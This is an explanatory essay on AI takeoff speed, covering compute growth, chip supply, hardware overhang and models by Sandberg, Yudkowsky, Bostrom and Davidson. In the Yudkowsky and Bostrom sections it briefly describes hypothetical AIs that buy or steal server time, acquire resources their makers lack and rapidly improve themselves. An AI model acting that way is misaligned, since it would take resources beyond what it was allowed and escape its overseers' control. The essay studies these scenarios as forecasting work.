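# Does AI takeoff become smoother when frontier compute can grow only as fast as chip factories and power supply?

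## How the largest training run depends on chip factories and power

Companies make their most capable AI models in training runs, long calculations in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast set of examples. Researchers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in FLOP, arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers. By 2025 the largest held over 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

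The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the total computing power of chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. Training runs could outgrow the supply because leading developers used a rising share of it. Once that share can rise no further, the largest runs can grow only as fast as the world makes chips and builds and powers the data centres that hold them.

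People have long disagreed about whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, would be smooth or sudden. A smooth takeoff would spread over years, with visible steps along the way, while a sudden one would take months. Factories and power plants expand slowly, so a takeoff that had to wait for them might be slow too. Much depends on hardware slack (many writers say hardware overhang), meaning compute that exists or that someone could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for frontier AI. A developer with a promising new method can scale it up at once if there is plenty of slack, but otherwise has to wait for chips. The open question is whether a shortage of slack would make powerful AI arrive more gradually, or whether better software running on the same chips could still produce sudden jumps.

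### Four factors and their growth

At any date, four factors fix the size of the largest training run:

largest run = world compute stock × developer's share × part of that share given to the run × running time

The world compute stock is the combined speed of all AI chips installed and running, in FLOP per second. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts express the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers of eight binary digits) with that of the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's rate at 1,979 trillion such operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

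Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes an estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Suppose one developer has a tenth of them, roughly OpenAI's position at the time, and puts a tenth of its chips on one run for 100 days. Then 160,000 H100-equivalents work for 8.64 million seconds, and the run comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A real run would get less because chips stand idle while data moves between them, and that loss can be counted in the third factor.

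The relation is true by definition, so it cannot settle anything alone. Its use is to show where growth can come from. If the stock triples in a year, the developer's share rises by a third and the other two factors hold still, the run grows 3 × 1.33 = 4×. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and so growth rates add:

growth of the run = growth of the stock + growth of the share + growth of the part given to the run + growth of the running time

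If the stock of compute triples in a year, that adds 1.58 doublings to the size of the largest training run. If the run's share of the stock also rises by a third, that adds 0.42, for a total of two doublings, or 4×.

Every term except the growth of the chip stock must eventually fall to zero. A developer that starts with 5% of the world's chips and doubles its share every year has 80% after four years and cannot double it again. The share given to a single run also cannot exceed 100%, and its practical limit is much lower because experiments and paying users need chips too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what comes before the run that produces a named model: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas, and whole models that companies never release. Running time has no fixed limit, but a developer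 who let one run go on for years would finish it with outdated methods and chips, since chip performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Once the developer's share, the run's share and the running time stop rising, the run grows only as fast as the chip stock, or more slowly if the developer has to move chips from training to serving customers.

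Training runs have grown 4.1× a year and Nvidia's chips 2.3×, which leaves about 1.8× a year for those terms to explain. The comparison is crude, since the two figures start nine years apart and the second covers a single designer. Epoch AI puts growth for all the major designers together at about 3.3× a year since 2022, which leaves only about 1.25×. On those figures, losing the rising share would have a fairly mild effect, with the largest run growing 36× in three years instead of the 69× of the old trend. Slower growth in the stock itself could matter a good deal more.

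### Stock and yearly production

The stock of chips is all the chips in place at a given time, and yearly production is the number factories add to it each year. The stock's growth rate can fall sharply even while production is rising.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that this stock had tripled during the year. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million at the start of the year, and companies added about 13.3 million. The table below projects the stock under two assumptions. In the first, factories add 13.3 million every year. In the second, additions grow 2.5× a year, the pace Epoch AI finds for quarterly additions since 2024 (in 2023 it was roughly 6×).

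| End of year | Stock if additions stay flat (millions) | Growth in the year | Stock if additions grow 2.5× a year (millions) | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.0× | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 1.7× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 47 | 1.4× | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 60 | 1.3× | 345 | 2.5× |

In the flat case, factories repeat their record year three times, and the stock's annual growth still falls from 3× to 1.3×. To keep tripling the stock, factories would have to add 40 million in 2026 and another 120 million in 2027. Over time, the stock's growth rate approaches the growth rate of additions, so even if chip makers keep increasing additions 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow somewhat.

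In the flat case, the stock still triples between 2025 and 2028, and with constant shares the largest run triples too. By this arithmetic, a freeze in production would slow growth but not stop it abruptly.

The 20 million figure counts chips delivered, many of which were not yet running. The Epoch AI estimate of the working stock at the end of 2025 is about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The count also does not subtract retired chips. This hardly matters while production grows fast, since most of the stock is only a year or two old, but it would matter a lot under flat production. If chips lasted five years, the stock would then stop growing once it reached five years' output, about 67 million.

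### The links between a factory and a running chip

Making AI chips starts with logic wafers, silicon discs 12 inches across on which a fabrication plant prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each wafer yields dozens of the pieces, called dies, that go into AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the leading dies, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory that feed data to the logic and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on one base. The finished chips go into data centres, which need servers, cooling, networks and power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

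Chip output grows only as fast as the slowest link in the supply chain. If that link is memory, doubling the number of wafers yields no extra chips. This is a point in favour of gradual growth, because a sudden jump in the compute stock would require every link to expand sharply at about the same time. But chips can pile up in warehouses when power is missing, as Epoch AI points out, and once the power arrives, the amount of compute in use can jump by the size of the pile.

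Making chips with existing capacity takes much less time than adding capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a plant finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, that memory and packaging enter production about eight weeks before the sale, and that the chip starts operating half a quarter to two quarters after it. On these assumptions, it takes roughly four to eight months to get from a finished wafer to a working chip. A new fabrication plant or power station can take several years from the decision to build it to the day it runs. A surge of orders can therefore use up spare capacity within months, after which supply barely grows.

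### Effective compute, and four things that can be smooth or sudden

So far compute has meant operations performed. What a developer gets out of them also depends on software progress: better algorithms, better data, better training methods. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Efficiency here is measured relative to a starting date. If this year's methods reach a given level of performance with a quarter of the operations needed at that date, efficiency is 4, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the older methods. Effective compute is the size of the run multiplied by efficiency, so their annual growth factors also multiply. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the largest run quadruples. Effective compute then grows 12× a year. If the run's growth slows to 1.7× a year, the first-year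 figure in the flat case above, effective compute grows about 5× a year. Software efficiency would have to grow about 7× a year, instead of 3×, to restore the old pace. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that do research could produce such an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

"Smooth" and "sudden" can therefore apply to at least four things, which people often run together.

The case for smoothness is strongest for physical compute, because it is limited by chip factories and power, but how smooth its growth looks depends on the measure. In a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run agentic AI (systems that work through long tasks with little supervision) had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6×. Counting operations per second leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which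 matter a great deal when a trained model is running. A stock of chips that seems to grow steadily in H100-equivalents may be growing considerably faster for particular uses.

Effective compute can jump with no new hardware at all, if someone finds a much better method and others can copy it in weeks.

Capability, the range of tasks a model can do, need not grow evenly with effective compute. Suppose a task has twenty steps and any mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks abrupt to anyone who cares only about the finished task. Conversely, a large increase in effective compute may improve a test score only slightly if the model already does most of what the test measures.

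A model's effects on the world come last and depend on much besides the model. The World Wide Web spread quickly because computers, modems, telephone lines and demand were already in place, according to Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). A new technology without such groundwork can take decades to matter. Running copies of a trained model, called inference, also requires chips from the same stock used for training, so a shortage could hold back the effects of a capability that arrived suddenly.

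Takeoff in the strict sense concerns capability, so an argument about limits on physical compute needs two further assumptions to show that takeoff will be smoother. The first is that software progress will not speed up enough to offset the slower growth in compute, and the second is that capability follows effective compute without large jumps. Someone who accepts the limits on chips and power can still expect a sudden takeoff if they reject either assumption.

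### Why slack depends on the algorithms of the day

Slack sounds like a fact about hardware, a count of spare chips. Part of it is. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Second Thoughts notes, the world was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to new designs with little trouble. Much of the growth since then came from redirecting that capacity, a reserve that the essay expects to run down. (Its claim that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 looks too high. At the essay's own doubling time of seven months the rise would be under 200×.)

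But those gaming chips were slack for language models only because researchers had found methods that kept improving with more compute. Idle chips are not slack for a method that gains nothing from using more of them. Slack can therefore appear without any change in the hardware, when someone finds a method that can use the existing chips.

Surplus compute can also appear when a better method needs less of it. The 16 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP if they ran at full capacity for 100 days. If some capability takes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, or 3.7% of that total, the developer in that example falls well short, because it gives only 1% of the world's stock to its largest run. If a better method cuts the requirement tenfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, the same developer can do the run almost three times over on the chips it already has,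 and much smaller firms can do it too.

For this reason, full use of the world's chips would not prove that no slack remained. Even if every chip were in use and every developer had reached the limit of its share, much of the computation might still be work that a better algorithm would make unnecessary. It is very hard to know in advance how much of this hidden slack will remain at a given date, because that depends on methods nobody has found yet.

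## 2010 to 2014: why hardware-limited AI was expected to take off gradually

The expectation that scarce hardware would make takeoff more gradual goes back to an October 2010 talk at a European conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. The speakers were Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford. They examined an older argument about when human-level AI would arrive and ended with a claim about how fast progress would be afterwards.

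### From cheap hardware to human-level AI

The older argument starts from the steady improvement of computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power and memory in the 2020s. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the general form of this argument, in which processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and people will probably develop human-level AI within twenty years after that, so it will probably exist before 2060.

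Critics mostly disputed the claim that cheap hardware would lead to working software, since having a fast machine does not mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, conceded much of this. Faster hardware had brought clear gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields the link between hardware and performance was weak, and better software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen nearly as much.

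Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people must take one after another. Ten thousand researchers working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten, because important inventions are rare and researchers must wait for an experiment's results before moving on.

The evidence Sandberg recorded is dated. It predates language models that kept improving with more compute, and AI now looks much more dependent on hardware than it did in 2010.

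### Early and soft, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg did not need to settle whether hardware or software was holding AI back. They asked what would follow in each case.

If hardware is the limit, researchers build a human-level AI more or less as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it. Sandberg pictured a project running on a future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer then on order for an American government laboratory. One AI, or a handful, would take up the whole machine. He assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it runs on, whether the extra hardware goes into more copies, faster ones or bigger ones. With no spare hardware, the AI can do little more research the day after it arrives than on the day itself. Its contribution grows as its makers acquire more computing power, and any intelligence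 explosion (AI building better AI, which builds better AI again) can go no faster than they acquire it.

If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become good enough for human-level AI, while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, the available machines can immediately run many human-level AIs or a few very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and thought it made a rapid and sharp intelligence explosion possible.

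A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose the largest affordable machine in a certain year can just run one human-level AI, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend in how many transistors fit on a chip). If the software is ready that year, the number of AIs grows from one to 32 after a decade and about a thousand after two. If the software is ready twenty years later, about a thousand AIs can start on the first day.

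Optimists about software should therefore expect an early takeoff that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, and pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg added that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a takeoff both late and smooth. He regarded a sharp takeoff as dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, and developers would have strong incentives to compromise on safety and little time to make the AIs docile. He raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. He called the argument "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep", which is fair, since it compares two starting points without modeling what happens after either.

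### Two meanings of "overhang"

The word caught on, but its meaning shifted. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, wrote of a "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, cites that chapter and defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, stays closer to Sandberg's usage. It describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software.

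The AI Impacts definition covers chips that pile up for lack of suitable software. LessWrong's covers the hidden slack discussed earlier, which a better algorithm can free up even when every chip is busy.

### Yudkowsky and the speed of reinvestment

Shulman and Sandberg had mostly described the arrival of the first human-level AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), took up what happens next. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets from putting its improvements back into its own design.

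He introduced it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to through fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, the ones released at once, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

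Yudkowsky sketched three futures for AI on this scale. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that does *w* units of work gets back only log *w*. A million units of work return about 14, and adding those 14 to the million raises the next return by only about 0.0001%. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. The first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up slowly enough to give people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate that MIRI (2013) published as a book.

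In an "explosion", the prompt k is well above 1. The AI improves without waiting for new chip factories, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers. When those gains run out, it is smart enough to design proteins that build molecular machinery, which it uses to make its own faster processors.

Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy with uranium, but the distinction between prompt and delayed returns fits the hardware question well. Returns from new factories arrive after years, like delayed neutrons, while returns from better software arrive in days or weeks. If AI research needs both to keep growing, the speed of factory construction limits its growth, and takeoff is gradual even if the eventual returns are enormous. If software returns alone can sustain growth, the time it takes to build a factory hardly matters.

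Yudkowsky based his expectation of large returns mainly on human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in thinking ability did not become exponentially harder to find. People have also never been able to use what they learned from science to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could expand or speed up its own. He called his short version of the evolutionary point "incredibly oversimplified". The point also has little bearing on compute, because evolution ran its trials on a vast number of animals at once, while an AI developer has a fixed number of chips on which to test ideas. He presented his paper as stating an open problem and did not claim to have measured k.

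### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these strands together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group that autumn, he described growth by a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. It would rise faster still after what he called the crossover, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

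How the two terms change decides the shape of the curve. If both hold still, intelligence rises by the same amount each month. If the AI does all the work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance holds still, growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time. For the doublings to get shorter and shorter, the ratio has to rise faster than intelligence does. Let it rise with the square, as in

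dI/dt = I² / 18

where *t* counts months and *I* starts at 1. The solution is I = 18 / (18 − t). Intelligence doubles in nine months, doubles again in four and a half, then in two and a quarter, and at month 18 the formula gives infinity. Bostrom had a curve of his own that blows up at 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his warning that recalcitrance could not stay constant as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, and that he intended the equations "for illustration only".

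Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. By these definitions, a five-year takeoff with visible steps is moderate, though many people would now call it smooth. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

Hardware overhang was one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. A project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines, and if AI then drove up the price of hardware, makers might quickly install more. He treated algorithms separately, and thought their recalcitrance was hard to judge but could be very low if a single missing insight came last. A shortage of chips makes it hard for a project to grow by adding hardware, but it need not affect the search for insights, except by limiting how many experiments researchers can run.

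The crossover depends on hardware too. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of weak feedback. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would come only about 0.05% faster. The feedback gets strong only when a project supplies most of its own inputs. Chips and electricity come from other companies, so a project that needed large amounts of new compute for each improvement would be some way from the crossover, however good its AI researchers were.

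Readers soon doubted that there would be an overhang. A commenter in the reading group found it surprising that a project would reach human-level AI on very little hardware if more was cheap and helpful, since it would surely have been using more already. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, similarly argues that researchers with a promising system would be running it near the limit of the available hardware, where testing it would take considerable time. The essay treats something very close to Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case as normal.

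Another commenter in the reading group suggested two ways that hardware-limited AI could still take off suddenly. The right algorithm might not work until some last piece was in place, so nobody would have had a reason to buy the hardware earlier. Or the AI might earn or steal resources that its makers lacked, though this would help a few people in a basement much more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Large companies have since spent heavily on AI, and a cheap breakthrough in a basement now looks unlikely. It is harder to rule out an algorithm that works only once it is complete.

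### What the first project can afford, and what the world has

Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case concerns the budget of whoever builds the first human-level AI. A project can spend its whole budget and still use a tiny part of the world's computers. Once it shows a result, investors and governments will offer far more money, which it can use to buy or rent machines that were doing other work. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips chose to put only a tenth of them on its largest run, so the run used a hundredth of the world's AI compute.

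This gap would close if the leading developers already had as large a share of the chips as they could get and were using them fully for frontier AI. More money would then mostly raise prices and lengthen the queue at the factories. The premise would hold more firmly than Shulman and Sandberg needed, because the shortage would limit everyone, including a rich newcomer.

A gradual takeoff would be faster now than it sounded in 2010, however. Sandberg expected the early kind of takeoff to begin at the pace of Moore's law, or whatever succeeded it. At a doubling every two years, a hundredfold increase in hardware takes about 13 years. Factories still limit growth, but the computing power of AI chips from the major designers has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes under four years.

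### Building an AI and running it

Sandberg used a single quantity, the hardware needed to run a human-level AI, to decide both when the first one appears and how many copies can follow. That works for a program that people write by hand, where most of the calculation happens when it runs. It fails for today's systems, which developers first train at great expense and can then run much more cheaply. When training ends, the chips that did it are free:

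copies at the start = chips used for training ÷ chips needed to run one copy

If training takes 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, the same chips can then run 10,000 copies at once. If the developer spread the same training over ten times as long, it would need a tenth of the chips and could run a tenth as many copies at the end. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, puts the number of copies in the millions for systems like today's language models.

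So a project can have too little hardware to train a human-level AI any earlier and still have an overhang, meaning enough hardware to run many copies, when it succeeds. A lack of spare hardware elsewhere doesn't prevent this, because the developer already owns the chips. Limited hardware would mean that few copies can run only if training and running required similar amounts of compute, and for these systems they do not.

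Two things weaken the conclusion. Paying users and the next training run will compete for the chips. The serial bottleneck also limits the copies. If ten thousand people cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, neither can ten thousand human-level AIs, at least until they think much faster than people, and even then their experiments will take time. This counts against Sandberg's sharp case as much as his gentle one, because he explained a late arrival by saying that extra researchers add little, then expected a sharp explosion partly because there would suddenly be so many more researchers.

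### What happens when the first AI improves the software

Even if the first human-level AI fills the largest available machine, cutting the compute it needs by a factor of ten would let ten copies run on the same chips. Hardware therefore limits growth only while software efficiency stays the same, and Sandberg's own survey had found that software often brought larger jumps than hardware did.

His pairing of an early takeoff with a soft one has a further difficulty. He expected takeoff to come early if AI software turned out to be easy to develop. But then the first AI should also find its software fairly easy to improve, so people who are optimistic about software have the most reason to expect rapid gains on a fixed stock of chips.

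The best reply applies to algorithms the point commenters made about Bostrom's overhang. In a hardware-limited world, every saving in compute brings human-level AI closer, so researchers will have looked hard for savings and found the easy ones before they reach it. How far this holds depends on how quickly returns diminish, the k that Yudkowsky left open. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a later attempt to estimate it. Scarce chips alone don't settle the matter, since they give researchers a reason to save compute but also limit the experiments they can run to learn how.

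### Jumps after a gradual start

Sandberg said that early takeoffs would grow with hardware "at the start", but he did not say that they would stay gradual. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, press this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run, but is clever enough to find new algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, a thousand smarter-than-human AIs are running at thousands of times human speed. The new chips would still have to be manufactured, but the new algorithms could run on existing ones. If those algorithms cut the compute an AI needs a thousandfold, a fully used stock of chips would become a very large overhang.

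They support this with historical thresholds such as the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was gradual on the scale of a human life but too fast for other animals to adapt. They also argue that efficiency must have plenty of room to improve, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because one data centre serves a great many users at once, and the brain's efficiency comes partly from its physical make-up, which software changes can't copy onto existing chips.

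The 2010 argument has also been used to justify advancing AI quickly. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did this in 2023 by citing the danger of an overhang, in which hardware runs ahead of software, and then set about building far more computing hardware. Building hardware faster helps prevent an overhang only as long as software keeps up. If known methods stop improving while factories keep adding chips, compute will accumulate before the next good idea, and AI that arrived early and gradually could still make the sharp jump that Sandberg expected if AI arrived late.

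## 2023 to 2025: takeoff models in which AI speeds up chip design and chip making

Arguments from 2010 to 2014 mostly treated hardware progress as independent of AI, and assumed that AI would either be held back by hardware or already have plenty of it. Yudkowsky did expect AI to design its own processors eventually, but he did not estimate how much it might speed up the chip industry before then. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) did estimate this. Tom Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In his economic model, AI takes over parts of software research and chip design long before it can do all of either, so each gain brings the next one sooner. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can try their own assumptions.

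### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Bostrom had measured takeoff from human-level AI onwards. Davidson thought the period before that mattered more, when AI goes from having a huge effect on the economy to being able to do every cognitive task people do. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from the change and could rearrange their work for it within a year, and if there are enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task now. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since about half of the world's $100 trillion of output pays for labour, and a fifth of that is $10 trillion.

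What AI can do in the model depends on the effective compute of the largest training run, which Davidson split by cost:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

He assumed that 2020 algorithms could have produced fully capable AI given enough compute. His median guess for the amount needed was 10³⁶ FLOP, and better software lowers it. The model therefore excludes the case that worried Sandberg most, in which AI needs a missing idea that no amount of compute could replace.

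The gap AI must cross during takeoff is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train the AI at the end and at the start. Davidson's best guess was 10,000×, but he thought anything from 10× to 100 million× plausible, and the evidence is correspondingly loose. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimated that GPT-3 used about 300 times the effective compute of its predecessor GPT-2. He guessed that two more steps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, a gap of about 90,000×. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. If AI models followed the same rule, a model ten times larger would gain about 110 points, and training it would take about 100 times the compute. Evidence from the game of Go also suggests a smaller gap. Each doubling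 of training compute gave the program AlphaGo 300 to 700 rating points, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, so four to nine doublings cover the range.

The comparisons with brains and Go treat ability as a single scale, but AI's abilities are much more lopsided than that. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. If AI automates a fifth of tasks through strengths like this, the remaining four-fifths may be far harder. Davidson also saw a reason for a narrow gap. The parts of a job depend on one another, so firms may get little use from AI until it can do nearly all of a job.

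### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Davidson expected spending to surge once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI could earn. From then on, in his estimate, world spending on compute doubles about every three years. He based this on the chip industry's revenue, the time it takes to build a fabrication plant, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, and software efficiency every 2.2 years. The part of the world's compute that goes to the largest run roughly doubles each year until it reaches a cap. (His summary describes this as tripling, but the growth rate he gives beside it works out at a doubling, and the doubling fits his totals.)

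Together, these factors make the effective compute of the largest training run grow about 5× a year. Once the run can't take a larger share of the world's chips, growth falls to about 2.5× a year. Davidson assumed that the rising share would supply a factor of ten, so the remaining 1,000× of a 10,000× gap would take about eight years at the slower pace.

If the share could not rise at all, crossing the same gap would take ten years. That delay is modest, but it is proportionally larger for smaller gaps. Crossing a 100× gap takes two and a half years with the tenfold rise in share and five without it. A cap on the share of chips therefore proportionally slows the fastest takeoffs the most. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the report, Davidson wrote that using a larger fraction of the world's chips "plays a central role" in takeoffs of less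 than a year.

Davidson's figures for chip supply now look low. If spending and FLOP per dollar each double every three years, factories' yearly output of compute grows about 1.6× a year, while Epoch AI finds that additions to the stock of AI chips have grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Some of that growth came from factories switching over from other chips, which they can do only once. If the 2.5× rate lasted, the effective compute of a training run using a fixed share of AI chips would grow about 3.4× a year at his pace of software progress, and would cover a 10,000× gap in seven and a half years rather than ten.

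### What automation adds

For the effect of AI on research, Davidson used a method from growth economics. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in some line of work. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and output doubles provided AI keeps up on its own half. Developers can then run far more AIs than there were people. This raises output further, up to a ceiling that the unautomated tasks impose. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, the gain lies between two values:

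smallest gain = 1 / (1 − x)

largest gain = 1 / (1 − x)³

The power of three reflects Davidson's guess about how much scarce human work slows the rest. Output is multiplied by 1.25 to about 2 at 20% automation, by 2 to 8 at 50%, and by 4 to 64 at 75%.

The same formula applies to research on software and on chips. Some research tasks, however, require equipment, whether people or AI do them. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AIs with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times as fast. In software research, the equipment is the computers that run experiments.

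His simple calculation without automation gave a takeoff of about eight years. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gave about 12 years, which fell to about five once AI could do part of the research. Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the median was about three years. Part of the drop from five years to three came from discarding input combinations under which AI would already have automated more than 1% of the economy. That ruled out many of the wide gaps and cut the median gap from 10,000× to about 2,000×.

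| Chance that takeoff is at least this short | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

All of these assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson's own estimates have a wider spread because he allowed for things outside the model. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which would shorten takeoff, and he expected delays in gathering data and putting AI to work, which would lengthen it. His median rises from three years to five when takeoff is measured from the automation of a fifth of AI research instead of a fifth of the whole economy. He thought AI research would be easier to automate, so its automation would already be well along by the time a fifth of the economy was automated.

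In Davidson's model, takeoff speed depends most on how much compute it takes to train fully capable AI. If he lowered his median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, his chance of a takeoff shorter than a year would rise from about 25% to about 40%. Sandberg expected the opposite, with a gentle takeoff if AI arrives early and a sharp one if it arrives late, because hardware would have piled up for years. Davidson's model differs because when AI arrives early, the gap between partly and fully capable AI is small and the largest training run still uses a tiny part of the world's chips, so developers can scale it up fast. If AI is hard, they have already used up that room before it arrives. Sandberg's late jump could still happen if AI is delayed by a missing idea while hardware accumulates.

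In the model, AI far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks soon after it can do all of them, and Davidson's best guess for the gap was less than a year. He expected AI to multiply software research effort more than tenfold, and the first doubling of software efficiency after that to take a month or less. He acknowledged that slow experiments or training runs lasting months could slow this progress. Most writers use "takeoff" to mean this later period, and his reasons for expecting it to be so short mainly concern software.

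### Where factories enter the model

Davidson fitted his model to history and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending grows slowly at first even when annual budgets surge. If annual spending goes from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. AI could shorten this delay by doing many years' worth of design work quickly, but the delays after the research stage depend on machinery.

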